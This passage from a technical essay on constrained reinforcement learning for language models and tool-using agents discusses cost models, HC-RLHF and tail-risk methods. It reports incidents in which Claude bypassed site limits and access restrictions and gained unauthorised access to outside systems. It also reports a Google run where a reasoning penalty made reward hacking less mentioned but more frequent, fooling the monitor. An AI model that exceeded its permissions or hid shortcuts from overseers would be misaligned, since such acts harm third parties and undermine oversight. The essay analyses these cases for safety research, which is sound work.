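Outside a simulator, the remedy would defeat the purpose of a constraint on training. If 5% of two million training steps were violations, the agent would commit 100,000 violations, however safe the main policy became. Yang and colleagues state that the method is for simulators and does not make training itself safe. For real-world training, they suggest committing the violations only inside a model of the environment. But a learned model has a similar weakness, because it may be least accurate in the dangerous states the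 agent has avoided.

When harm increases gradually, near misses may be a safer source of data, such as crossing DrQ's tightened voltage limit but not the real one. Deliberately seeking them would need its own margin, and the battery would have to behave similarly on both sides of the tightened limit. For a hazard with no warning zone, such as a part that breaks suddenly, the examples have to come from a simulator, earlier accidents or tests on equipment that the operator is willing to lose.

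## Language models and tool-using agents

Language models are programs that write text in response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training them, including those that work as agents by browsing websites, running code and filling in forms. Developers who want to limit the harm a model does must first learn a measure of harm from human judgements, because no sensor can measure how harmful a text is in the way that one measures a battery's voltage.

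### Reward models and cost models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and an episode usually lasts one step. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

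*Safe RLHF* (2023) added a cost model, which learns from separate comparisons of which response is more harmful. The training problem becomes

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ L

where R is the reward model's score and C the cost model's. The algorithm is a primal-dual method that tracks a moving average of recent costs, so the constraint acts during training but responds only to violations that have already happened.

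Very harmless responses can also cancel out a harmful one. If L is 0, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, so they satisfy the constraint.

### A confidence margin and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the candidate-and-test design of Thomas and colleagues to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a stricter limit:

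(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ L

It then runs the safety test on prompts kept aside for this purpose.

This looks like the Cantelli margin, but K accounts only for sampling error in the average cost, so it shrinks as the sample sizes increase. With batches of 64 responses, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the formula gives K = 0.69. If the average cost is 0.69 standard deviations below the limit, about a quarter of responses exceed the limit when costs are Gaussian, and up to 68% could under Cantelli's bound, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance.

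In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose expected cost exceeded the limit. Its failure rate is therefore below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tested five cost limits, with one run each. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. The largest models had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The guarantee covers only models that the algorithm itself returns, and Prinster and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained.

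### Tail risk and chance constraints

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, sorts both sets of costs, matches them rank by rank, and averages the amounts by which the new model's cost is lower. Training must bring this average up to a chosen level κ. RAD uses optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance, to measure the gap between the two cost distributions, not to build an ambiguity set.

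The unweighted constraint counts any rank at which the new model is worse as zero improvement. Suppose the reference model's costs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the new model's are 0, 2, 4 and 20. The improvements are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.5, so the new model passes if κ is 1. Yet its worst cost has more than doubled, and its average cost has risen from 5 to 6.5. RAD can give the highest costs more weight, and if all the weight is on the top quarter, the new model fails. In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness.

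Other methods make tail risk the objective without setting a maximum acceptable risk. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve its worst responses, as measured by CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for a range of CVaR levels η, so that a user can choose a more or less cautious setting later.

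The closest match to a chance constraint is in *Beyond Average Safety* by Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), but it applies to supervised training, in which the model copies example answers. They start with a fixed list of prompts and safe answers. The log probability of the safe answer may fall by more than 0.1 from its value at the start of training in at most 5% of these examples. A fall of 0.1 makes an answer about 10% less likely.

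Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace each count with a slope:

max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) = max(0, 10Δ)

The average of this quantity must be at most 0.05. This condition guarantees the chance constraint on the listed examples but is stricter. If every safe answer becomes 0.6% less likely, the average is 0.06 and the model fails the condition, although no example is near the 10% threshold.

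At each training step, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the update that satisfies a barrier condition, much as a barrier filter corrects a robot's velocity. The guarantee requires exact values, but the algorithm estimates them from small batches. In a batch of ten safety examples, a single violation is at least twice the allowance. The method still outperformed seven other defences when half the training data consisted of harmful examples. The method has no ambiguity set, so the constraint does not extend to prompts outside the list.

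*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses ambiguity sets to protect a language model against a change in people's preferences. The method trains the model directly on human comparisons but has no safety constraint.

| Method | What it controls | When it acts | Ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Expected cost | During training, by adjusting a penalty | No |
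| HC-RLHF | Expected cost, with a confidence margin | During training, then in a held-out test | No |
| RAD | Costs compared with a reference model | During training, by adjusting a penalty | No |
| Liu and colleagues | CVaR, as an objective | During training, with no fixed limit | No |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of safety examples that get worse | At every step of supervised training | No |
| Distributionally robust preference optimisation | Performance when preferences change | During training, with no safety limit | Yes |

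There appears to be no published method that applies a distributionally robust chance constraint throughout the reinforcement learning of a language model.

### Sandboxes and live tools

This gap matters less for a model that only writes text than for a robot. During training, the response goes to a reward model and a cost model, and no user acts on it. A violation is a bad text in a *sandbox*, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. The developer can delete the text, so the safety of the finished model is what matters.

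An agent with live tools can affect other people before its training or testing is over. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by the company's language model, Claude:

- It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
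- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. The cases come from evaluations and internal use, not necessarily from training, but an agent training with the same tools could do the same things.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This restricts the environment rather than imposing a probabilistic constraint, so it has no η and needs no data about how often Claude misbehaves. However, Anthropic can no longer directly observe in these evaluations what Claude does on live websites.

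The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent). This rate is a poor guide to ordinary training because it comes from a hacking test without safeguards.

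A sandbox protects outside systems only if it is isolated from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A chance constraint might not have prevented this, because breaking into computers was the task and a cost function written for the simulation could have given these attacks a cost of zero.

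Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence about side effects during reinforcement learning itself, but it does not rule out milder ones. An automated search can also miss cases, and Anthropic's first search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

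Developers can also filter an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles a safety filter whose backup policy is to stop. As with other imperfect filters, an agent trained with such a filter in place may learn to exploit its gaps.

### Cost, distance and a safe start

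To put a distributionally robust chance constraint on such an agent, a designer would need a cost with a meaningful limit. The usual cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. It sets the probability that people judge response y more harmful than response y′ to

1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y′) − C(x, y)))

How well the cost model fits a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost leaves the fit unchanged but moves many responses from below zero to above it, so the comparisons alone cannot determine where a limit of zero should lie. According to Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its guarantee applies to a score whose zero point the comparisons do not determine.

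A Wasserstein ball also requires a distance between outcomes. Suppose the distance between two commands is the number of characters that differ. Instructions to pay 100 dollars and 900 dollars are then only one character apart. If every recorded command is harmless but one character away from a harmful one, a radius of 0.02 characters lets the opponent make 2% of commands harmful. For commands of up to 1,000 characters and δ = 0.02, the radius formula would require about 20 billion samples to reach even that radius, and it underestimates the number needed for data as complex as text.

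A distance based on meaning might do better, but it would have to place harmful commands far from harmless ones, so its designer would already need to know much of what makes a command harmful. RAD avoids this problem by measuring distances between costs, which makes it depend entirely on the cost model.

The usual RLHF penalty limits how far the model's behaviour moves from that of the reference model. It often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as some ambiguity sets do, but it does not describe uncertainty about prompts or the outside world. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the same kinds of prompts occur in training and in use, and warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. A model that fails on 1% of ordinary prompts could fail almost every time for someone who has found a prompt that triggers the failure.

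A safe start is the easiest requirement to meet, because a language model can refuse a request and an agent can usually stop. But stopping halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable. The agent also has to choose to stop, and in two of Anthropic's four categories, Claude got around a restriction instead.

### Satisfying the check only in appearance

A learned cost also causes a problem when the agent can lower its measured cost without behaving better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended.

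Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

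These figures show how a chance constraint could fail. Suppose the model takes shortcuts in 10% of episodes at first, and the rate rises by 26% to 12.6%. A monitor that detects only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning finds them in 8.9% of episodes at the start and 8.0% at the end. With a limit of η = 8.5%, the measured rate violates the constraint at the start and satisfies it at the end, even though the model takes more shortcuts.

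More data would not correct this, because the monitor has become less able to detect shortcuts as the model has changed. An ambiguity set around the monitor's results allows for sampling error but not for this decline. To fix the constraint, the designer would need an upper bound on the share of silent shortcuts, which the monitor cannot provide.

### Keeping one check out of training

Suppose two checks, A and B, each independently miss 10% of harmful outputs. If training penalises everything that A catches, the model may eventually produce only harmful outputs that A misses, though B would still catch 90% of them. If training had used both checks, the remaining harmful outputs would be ones that both miss, so the developer might see no failures on either check.

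Using both checks could still reduce total harm if the model doesn't learn to exploit their blind spots. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation pressure is low. The developer needs a separate check to tell whether training has exceeded that level of pressure.

HC-RLHF's safety test is only partly independent of training. It uses prompts kept out of the reinforcement learning stage, but scores the responses with the same cost model that guided training. The test can detect sampling error, but not responses that exploit errors in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4, a different language model, to compare responses to 100 unseen prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This supports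 HC-RLHF, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Even a separate check loses value if developers keep retraining a model until it passes, for the same reason that repeated tests do. It also works less well if it misses the same failures as the training check, which can happen when both were trained on the same human comparisons.

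Live tools make this separation harder, because a check that blocks harmful actions also affects what the agent learns. If a blocked task earns no reward, training favors harmful actions that the check misses. Discarding blocked episodes doesn't solve the problem, since training still rewards harmful actions that get through. A developer who trains an agent with live tools therefore needs one check that blocks actions and another that only records them and doesn't influence training. The second check can detect harmful actions that the first misses, but only after they have taken place.
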